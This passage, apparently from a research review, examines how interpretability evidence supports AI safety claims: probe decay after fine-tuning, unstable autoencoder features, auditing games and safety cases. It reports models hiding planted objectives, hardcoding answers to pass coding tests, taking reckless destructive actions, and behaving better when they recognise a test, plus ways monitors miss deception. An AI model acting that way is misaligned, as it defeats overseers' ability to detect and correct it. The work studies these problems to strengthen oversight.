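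Quantization, which stores the weights in a less precise number format, did little damage to the probes. AUC dropped by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of the tests, and no probe fell below 0.70, the threshold below which Duan treats a probe as unusable. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters caused such a drop in 43% of the tests and left about 14% of the probes unusable. Training adapters on a quantized model caused a drop in 54% of the tests.

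The damage also depended on what the probe was for. The next table combines all the updates, including the mostly harmless ones.

| What the probe detects | Tests with an AUC drop of at least 0.05 | Median change in the share caught, at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −12 points |
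| Unsafe requests among similar safe ones | 8% | −3 points |

A monitor with few false alarms can get much worse while its AUC hardly changes. For example, the median AUC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014. But the high-stakes examples came from artificial templates, so the exact figures may not apply to real conversations.

The fourth kind of probe was the most stable in Duan's tests, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports more damage in another experiment with the same set of requests. Standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUC in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after extra refusal training. Quantization alone again caused no comparable loss. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will keep working just because a similar one did in another model.

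In most cases the information was still in the updated model. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. This alone doesn't show that the old representation had moved, since new labels could have led the probe to a different signal. A second test is more informative. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model and fitted a transformation from the new activations back to the old ones:

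repaired score = old probe applied to (transformation × new activations)

This repaired all 111 of the stale probes in the test. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC, which is a loose standard, but the probes for personal information and harmful requests returned almost exactly to their old level. Transformations fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse. So the updated models still distinguished the same things in much the same way, but along different directions. The component-level claim was no longer true, but the claim that the model represents the distinction still was, as with the attention head localizations that became outdated after fine-tuning.

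None of the four tasks was deception, and the main tests used activations from prompts. In a small comparison, probes that read the model's responses lost 0.08 AUC, while probes that read prompts lost 0.03. Deception probes usually read responses, so they may need checking at least as often as prompt probes. Duan recommends rechecking every monitor after fine-tuning. Auditing only the updated model's outputs would not reveal the problem, because activations can change while behaviour stays the same.

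### Do two sparse autoencoders find the same features?

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders learn their features from unlabelled activations, so auditors can use them to look for properties that nobody has labelled. An auditor can see which features are active and read descriptions of them. The features are more useful for this if they belong to the model and are not just one of many possible ways to divide up its activations.

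Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The model was identical each time, so the parts differed because they depend on which autoencoder the researcher uses to define them, not because different parts carried out the same function.

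An older type of autoencoder that penalizes the total activation of the features was more consistent than a newer type (TopK) that keeps a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another autoencoder. The stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of wording.

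They also argue that the unstable features reflect a structure that does reappear. As a simplified example, suppose a model stores some information in a plane, and one state is the point three units right and three units up. One autoencoder might learn a "right" feature and an "up" feature, each with value 3. Another might learn a "diagonal" feature with value about 4.2. Both describe the point correctly and use the same plane, but they have no feature in common.

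This is a good reason to attach some claims to the plane instead of to a single feature, but it is less useful to an auditor looking for rare behaviour. A feature that matters only when a model conceals something would contribute little to predictions on average, so a low average effect doesn't show that a feature is unimportant. An auditor could train several autoencoders and treat a feature that appears in only one as a weaker basis for a claim.

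Features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A single feature in a small dictionary can become two or more in a larger one, which is known as feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for splitting among first-letter features in autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma models. It trained probes limited to k features and checked whether the F1 score jumped when k increased. The score rose sharply with a second feature for words beginning with L, but one feature was nearly enough for words beginning with N.

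Feature absorption is harder to notice. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at once. In a made-up example, one feature could respond to words that begin with L and another to the word "lion". Since "lion" begins with L, the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature on that word if the "lion" feature also represents its first letter. The general feature then responds to "lake" and "letter" but not to "lion". Anyone who tested it on a few common words would think it detected the first letter reliably.

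Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer features at once. A larger dictionary may therefore give more specific descriptions but have less dependable general features. The equivalent for a safety monitor would be a "deception" feature that stays inactive when a model falsifies its accounts, because a narrower feature for false accounts activates instead.

### What can an auditor infer from an inactive feature?

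An auditor can conclude from "no deception feature was active" that the model was not deceptive only if at least one of the monitored features is active whenever the model deceives. Researchers usually support a feature's label with evidence for the converse, that the model is deceiving whenever the feature is active. They look at examples where the feature is active and check whether they involve deception. A feature can pass this check perfectly and still be inactive during most deception.

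The missing premise can be false in several ways. The model may deceive in a way the feature doesn't cover, as when Goldowsky-Dill's probe failed on lies told under pressure. A narrower feature may have absorbed the relevant cases, or the autoencoder may have split the information among features the auditor hasn't labelled. The signal may be at another layer. The model may also say something misleading out of learned habit, without representing it as false. This last case isn't a lie by Cooney and colleagues' definition, but it could mislead a user just as badly.

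An inactive feature can still be evidence. How much it should lower an auditor's suspicion depends on the share of deceptive responses it misses:

odds of deception afterwards = odds before × (share of deceptive responses missed / share of honest responses passed)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a response is deceptive, and the monitor flags 1% of honest responses. If the monitor catches 73% of deceptive responses and doesn't flag this one, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 3%. If the monitor catches only 5%, the chance falls to 9.6%. Its balanced accuracy in the second case would be 0.52, the same as the median for Goldowsky-Dill's probe on lies that came from training.

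The calculation is easy, but nobody knows the miss rate for the lies that matter most. Cooney and colleagues explain that to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to escape", an auditor would need to estimate the miss rate on models known to lie. But showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states is itself a form of lie detection. The test cases therefore come from models whose lies some method can already detect, so the miss rate measured on them probably underestimates the rate for the lies that matter most.

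The auditor would also have to show that the model did not act differently because it recognized the test, and that the test was at least as demanding as the pressures of real training. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support claims this strong. They consider it more plausible to use a detector for a weaker purpose, as one of several tools for finding bad behaviour. A detector can serve that purpose even if it responds to something that merely tends to accompany lying.

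### Features as leads in an audit

Finding a planted behaviour is an example of the weaker use. In auditing games, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. In the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit the biases of the reward models that score responses during training. Three of the four teams found it.

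That count can't show how much any one tool contributed. The project also introduced techniques that need no access to activations, such as having the model write the user's next message, which may reveal what kind of conversations it was trained on. To compare tools, researchers have to repeat the investigation with and without each one, but human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

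*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and used several methods to train them not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation, it submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

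With chat alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another language model to write many opening passages for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, regardless of how the researchers had trained the behaviour.

Features helped a great deal, though, with one hidden behaviour, a scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when a user discussed specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Active features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. The best prompting tools did better still, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

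Here the agent used the features to decide what to ask, and the model's answers provided the evidence. A feature can be useful for this even if it isn't necessary for the behaviour, doesn't appear in a second autoencoder, and has a somewhat inaccurate label. If another seed produces different features, an auditor can use them to think of more questions. Instability makes features a poor basis for claims of absence, but it does much less harm here.

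An agent can fail to follow up a useful lead correctly. In another model, which cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into the code, the autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same features, so the low overall benefit reflects the agent as well as the tool.

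The benchmark also counts a run as successful if any of the ten guesses is right, so it does not measure false accusations, which could be a particular problem with this model. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about four of the hidden behaviours, it falsely admitted to them in about a fifth of its answers.

The less often an audit succeeds on similar models, the less it should reassure people when it finds nothing. The agent succeeded in only 22% of runs, averaged across the tools, on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing it. If a real model were equally hard to audit, finding nothing would be weak evidence that it had no hidden behaviour.

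### How system cards word their claims

Developers publish system cards that describe new models' abilities and safety test results. Some of Anthropic's cards use evidence from the models' internals and make claims at different levels.

According to the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used features and other methods "as practical tools for investigating model behavior". This is a modest claim, since it doesn't imply that a particular feature causes anything. It fits the evidence from AuditBench, where features could sometimes suggest what to test next.

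A model may behave better in a safety test because it recognizes the test, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated and then testing its behaviour. This intervention is the right kind of evidence for the component-level claim that these representations affect behaviour. The functional claim that the model would behave well without recognizing a test also requires evidence of exclusivity, meaning that the model has no other way to recognize the test. It might still recognize the test if it has another representation of being tested, or if later components compensate for the inhibition.

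The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 makes a bolder claim. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic says evidence from the model's internals suggests that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it takes them.

This is best classified as an algorithmic claim, because it attributes an intermediate result to the model, the judgement that its action crosses a line. Active features about wrongdoing would be observational evidence for it. They would show that the activations contain information related to transgression, but that information could come from the text the model is reading, such as an error message about missing permissions. Researchers could check this by comparing the same action with and without the user's permission. To show that the judgement affects what the model does next, they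 would also have to change the judgement and see whether the model acts differently.

The distinction matters because awareness affects how worried a developer should be. Cooney and colleagues point out that one dangerous action may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence that the model knowingly pursued a bad goal gives more reason to expect further attempts. A developer who infers awareness from a feature's label could mistake an accident for a deliberate act.

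By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, partly because of incidents. The assessment is a functional claim about outcomes. It covers whatever the model may do in use, so it is broader than the behavioural claims that evaluators can check with a test set. It does not refer to any component whose failure would count against it.

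## How can a safety claim be worded so that it can be checked?

A risk rating such as "low" is hard to check because it doesn't specify what observation would show it was wrong. A checkable claim needs more detail, but researchers disagree about whether to look for that detail in a model's parts, its overall behaviour or somewhere in between.

### Which level do researchers recommend?

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), recommend studying models from the top down. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing molecules. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks are. They also think mechanistic interpretability has a poor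 record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that were involved in one task, and those parts did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument about compression is a good reason not to expect a short explanation of a whole model. It is a weaker objection to a claim about one behaviour, and a list of test results leaves out rare cases just as a short explanation does. Representation engineering, the alternative proposed alongside this argument, still depends on components. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. These patterns are often directions in activation space, which are specific to one checkpoint, as attention heads are. Duan's monitors also relied on directions, and many got worse after fine-tuning.

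Potts responds to the criticism that interpretability has a poor record by listing improvements that came from it, including new model architectures inspired by induction heads. But most of his examples improved models' performance rather than their safety.

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that safety requires understanding the whole system, but they think researchers have to reach that understanding by finding out how the parts work together. Nobody can test every input, so developers need a way to anticipate how a model will respond to new ones. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck to it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which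 explained the mistake. An ordinary test can reveal this failure once someone thinks of trying the label. Knowing about the neurons gives researchers a reason to try it and to expect the same mistake with other objects.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that there is one correct level for studying a system. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems, and which matters most depends on what they want to know. Williams and colleagues also reject the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour, since a part's role is its contribution to what the system does. Their view seems right, but it would let a developer choose whichever level makes a model look safest. To prevent that, the developer should state the purpose of a claim before seeing the results.

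In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defends trying to understand networks completely. He compares it to using a debugger instead of guessing at a program's faults from its output. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a change is about to break it. Gao concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. One reader replied that an answer to a question about a model is reliable only if one can show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which self-repair and negative heads make hard in practice. This objection concerns exclusivity, which is also the hardest thing to show about a component.

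In late 2025, a team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete understanding as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging methods by how well they do on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the misbehavior rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

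Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. The Google DeepMind team partly accepts this. It warns that a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It adds that it is hard to verify whether a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test or from a side effect of the intervention. So even a claim based only on a method's usefulness has to specify the conditions in which it was useful.

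### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries have a standard way to set out such conditions, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The people who write a safety case are supposed to keep it up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

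A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. The claim might be that a chat product won't help anyone make a nerve agent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes an inability argument, which is that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. A developer could argue instead that a monitor will block dangerous answers. The choice affects what evidence about components has to show. If the model has a second route to the same knowledge, the inability argument fails, but the monitoring argument can still hold as long as the monitor also catches answers produced by that route.

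*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reported that no frontier AI company had published a safety case as of January 2025. Google DeepMind published one later that year about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. In October, Anthropic released a similar pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it. Both agreed with the report's overall risk rating but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Their reviews would have been less useful if Anthropic had published only the rating.

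Interpretability still plays a small part in these documents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats mechanistic evidence as a separate type but lists only six core references for it, compared with more than 20 for behavioural tests and other empirical evidence.

Developers have used interpretability mainly to argue that their tests can be trusted. In its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk as "very low but not negligible". In a passage about the same model, quoted on the broker Upstox's news page, Anthropic argued that the model's ability to recognize tests was not hiding important problems, partly because the company had also used interpretability tools and observed the model in pilot use. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that these tools suggested a later model, Claude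 Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. That is a good reason to doubt that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. The true share could be higher or lower than the tools detected.

Small differences in wording can mislead readers of these reports. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, then clarified three days later that its testers had attacked only one key part of the monitoring system. A reader of the first version could have wrongly concluded that the whole system had been attacked and had held up.

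Every safety case contains simplifications, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests listing them and showing that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. For example, "This is the refusal direction" may be true enough for a developer who wants a model to refuse slightly more often, but it could be dangerously false for one who wants to stop attackers from disabling refusal.

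### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a developer announces, "We removed the component that gives instructions for making nerve agents." "The component" implies that there is only one, and "removed" implies that the capability is gone for good. The sentence also doesn't specify a model, a set of requests or a standard for what counts as instructions.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed published claims for this kind of overstatement and put the share at about half, but that estimate is rough. Language models labelled the claims, and when seven models repeated the labelling with fixed instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also stress that the share reflects how people could read the claims, not whether the findings are wrong. In their checklist, they ask authors to state what they measured, what kind of evidence it provides, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, and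 where the claim stops applying.

The developer could replace the announcement with this:

| What to state | Wording |
|---|---|
| Function | Giving instructions that two chemists, using a written standard, would judge usable for making a nerve agent |
| Inputs covered | Single requests drawn at random from a stated pool of 50,000 in twelve languages |
| Test result | No usable instructions in 300 independent tests |
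| Known realizers | 60 MLP neurons in layers 9 to 12, whose weights we set to zero |
| Tests for other realizers | Two search methods and a co-ablation test found none, but we did not search for directions spread across several layers |
| Cost of relearning | The capability did not return after training on 10 million tokens of general chemistry. It returned after 2 million tokens about nerve agents, about as many as a model that had never seen such text needed |
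| Checkpoint | The 16-bit weights file with this fingerprint, used with our standard instructions and no tools |
| Events that void the claim | Any change to the weights, number format, instructions or tools, or the discovery of another realizer |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and in practice any change to the weights will change it. Anyone with the file can therefore check whether they have the model that the developer tested.

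The first three rows contain a behavioural claim, which would still be true if the developer had picked the wrong neurons and the model was refusing for some other reason. The next two rows are about components. The relearning row helps distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that still has it but doesn't output it. If the comparison model had needed far more than 2 million tokens, "removed" would have been the wrong word.

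The developer can also report how much the neurons mattered. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of performance that disappears with the components:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the components / original performance)

If the model gave usable instructions for 40% of the requests before the chosen neurons were removed and for none afterwards, those neurons' necessity is 100%. The recommended comparison is with removing the same number of random components. If removing 60 random neurons lowered the rate from 40% to 39%, their necessity would be 2.5%, so the chosen neurons evidently mattered more than most.

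A second score measures whether the edit also damaged other abilities:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of the effects on the target and the control behaviours

Suppose the edit lowered performance by 40 percentage points on the target, 4 points on ordinary chemistry questions and 1 point on medical ones. Specificity, the target's share of the total drop, is 40/45, or 89%. If the developer left chemistry out of the controls, the score would rise to 40/41, or 98%, though the edit would be no more precise. The score therefore means little without the list of controls, which should include the abilities most closely related to the target.

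These scores are useful only if other people can repeat the measurements. Anyone who writes "two search methods found none" should name the methods and the units they searched, because a search over whole heads can miss a mechanism that a search over neurons would find. Saying that the searches found no other realizer is also a weaker claim than saying that none exists.

### What can 300 tests establish?

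If a model fails on a share p of the requests in the pool, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance would be only 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If about 300 tests produce no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

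A failure rate of 1% might be acceptable for spelling mistakes but probably not for requests about nerve agents. If users sent 100,000 of those requests, a rate just under 1% would produce almost 1,000 usable answers. The actual rate may be lower, but the test result can't rule out one that high.

The calculation also depends on how the developer ran the tests. If the 300 prompts were 30 requests with ten near-identical wordings each, the results might be little better than 30 independent tests, which would give a bound of about 10%. If the developer had used the same 300 prompts to choose which neurons to remove, the model's success on them would be much weaker evidence about new requests. The bound on the true failure rate would also double, to about 2%, if the chemists failed to recognize half of the usable answers.

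Running more tests can't make up for a pool of requests that differs from real use. The bound applies only to requests drawn from this pool and sent to this checkpoint, so it doesn't cover long conversations, uploaded documents or attackers who search for a wording that works. It also assumes that the model responds to a test as it would to any other request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and running the original tests thousands more times would not have revealed this.

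### What does fine-tuning invalidate?

Suppose the developer now fine-tunes the model to give better medical advice. The original claim is still true of the original checkpoint, as Kim's local reductions would allow, but users are now talking to a different one. Different parts of the claim need different treatment:

| Part of the claim | Status for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Function and grading standard | Still usable, since they are definitions |
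| Pool of requests | Still usable if people will use the model in the same way |
| Failure rate below about 1% | Void until the developer runs new tests |
| Known realizers | Needs checking, since training may have changed the weights that were set to zero |
| No other realizers found | Void until the developer repeats the search |
| Cost of relearning | Void, since the fine-tuning may already have done part of the relearning |
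| Checkpoint | Replace the fingerprint |

The old evidence still helps predict what the new tests will find. If the medical data resembled the general chemistry text and contained fewer than 10 million tokens, the relearning experiment gives some reason to expect that the capability is still absent. The developer could run the 300 behavioural tests first, since one usable answer would mean fixing the model before running the other checks. But passing those tests would restore only the behavioural part of the claim. Fine-tuning can add components to a circuit without removing the old ones, as it did with Llama's box tracking, so the developer would need to repeat the search for other realizers even if the behaviour looked the same.

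Other changes can void the claim without any training. Storing the weights in a less precise format produces a different model, and a search tool could supply instructions that the model couldn't produce alone. MoSSAIC describes scenarios in which a dangerous function moves into external memory or tools, which is a reason to include the whole setup in the claim and not only the weights.

A claim may also need revising when people learn something new about a model that hasn't changed. If someone finds a second set of neurons that can produce the instructions, it is still true that the earlier searches found none, but that no longer supports the inability argument. If an attacker succeeds with a request outside the pool, the 1% bound still holds, but the pool was too narrow for the decision it was meant to support. A single failure within the pool doesn't contradict the bound either. In a fresh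 set of 300 tests, one failure would give an upper bound of about 1.6%. With a capability this dangerous, the developer should decide in advance whether one confirmed failure is enough to withdraw the model, because the pressure to explain it away afterwards will be strong.

Anthropic made a revision of this kind when it raised its rating of alignment risk after the incident disclosures.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model often can't carry out these checks itself. Barrett and colleagues worked through the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They concluded that a safety case for the underlying model would help such customers make a safety case for their own product, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one for their models. Without it, a customer who fine-tunes a model may not know which of the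 developer's assurances no longer apply.
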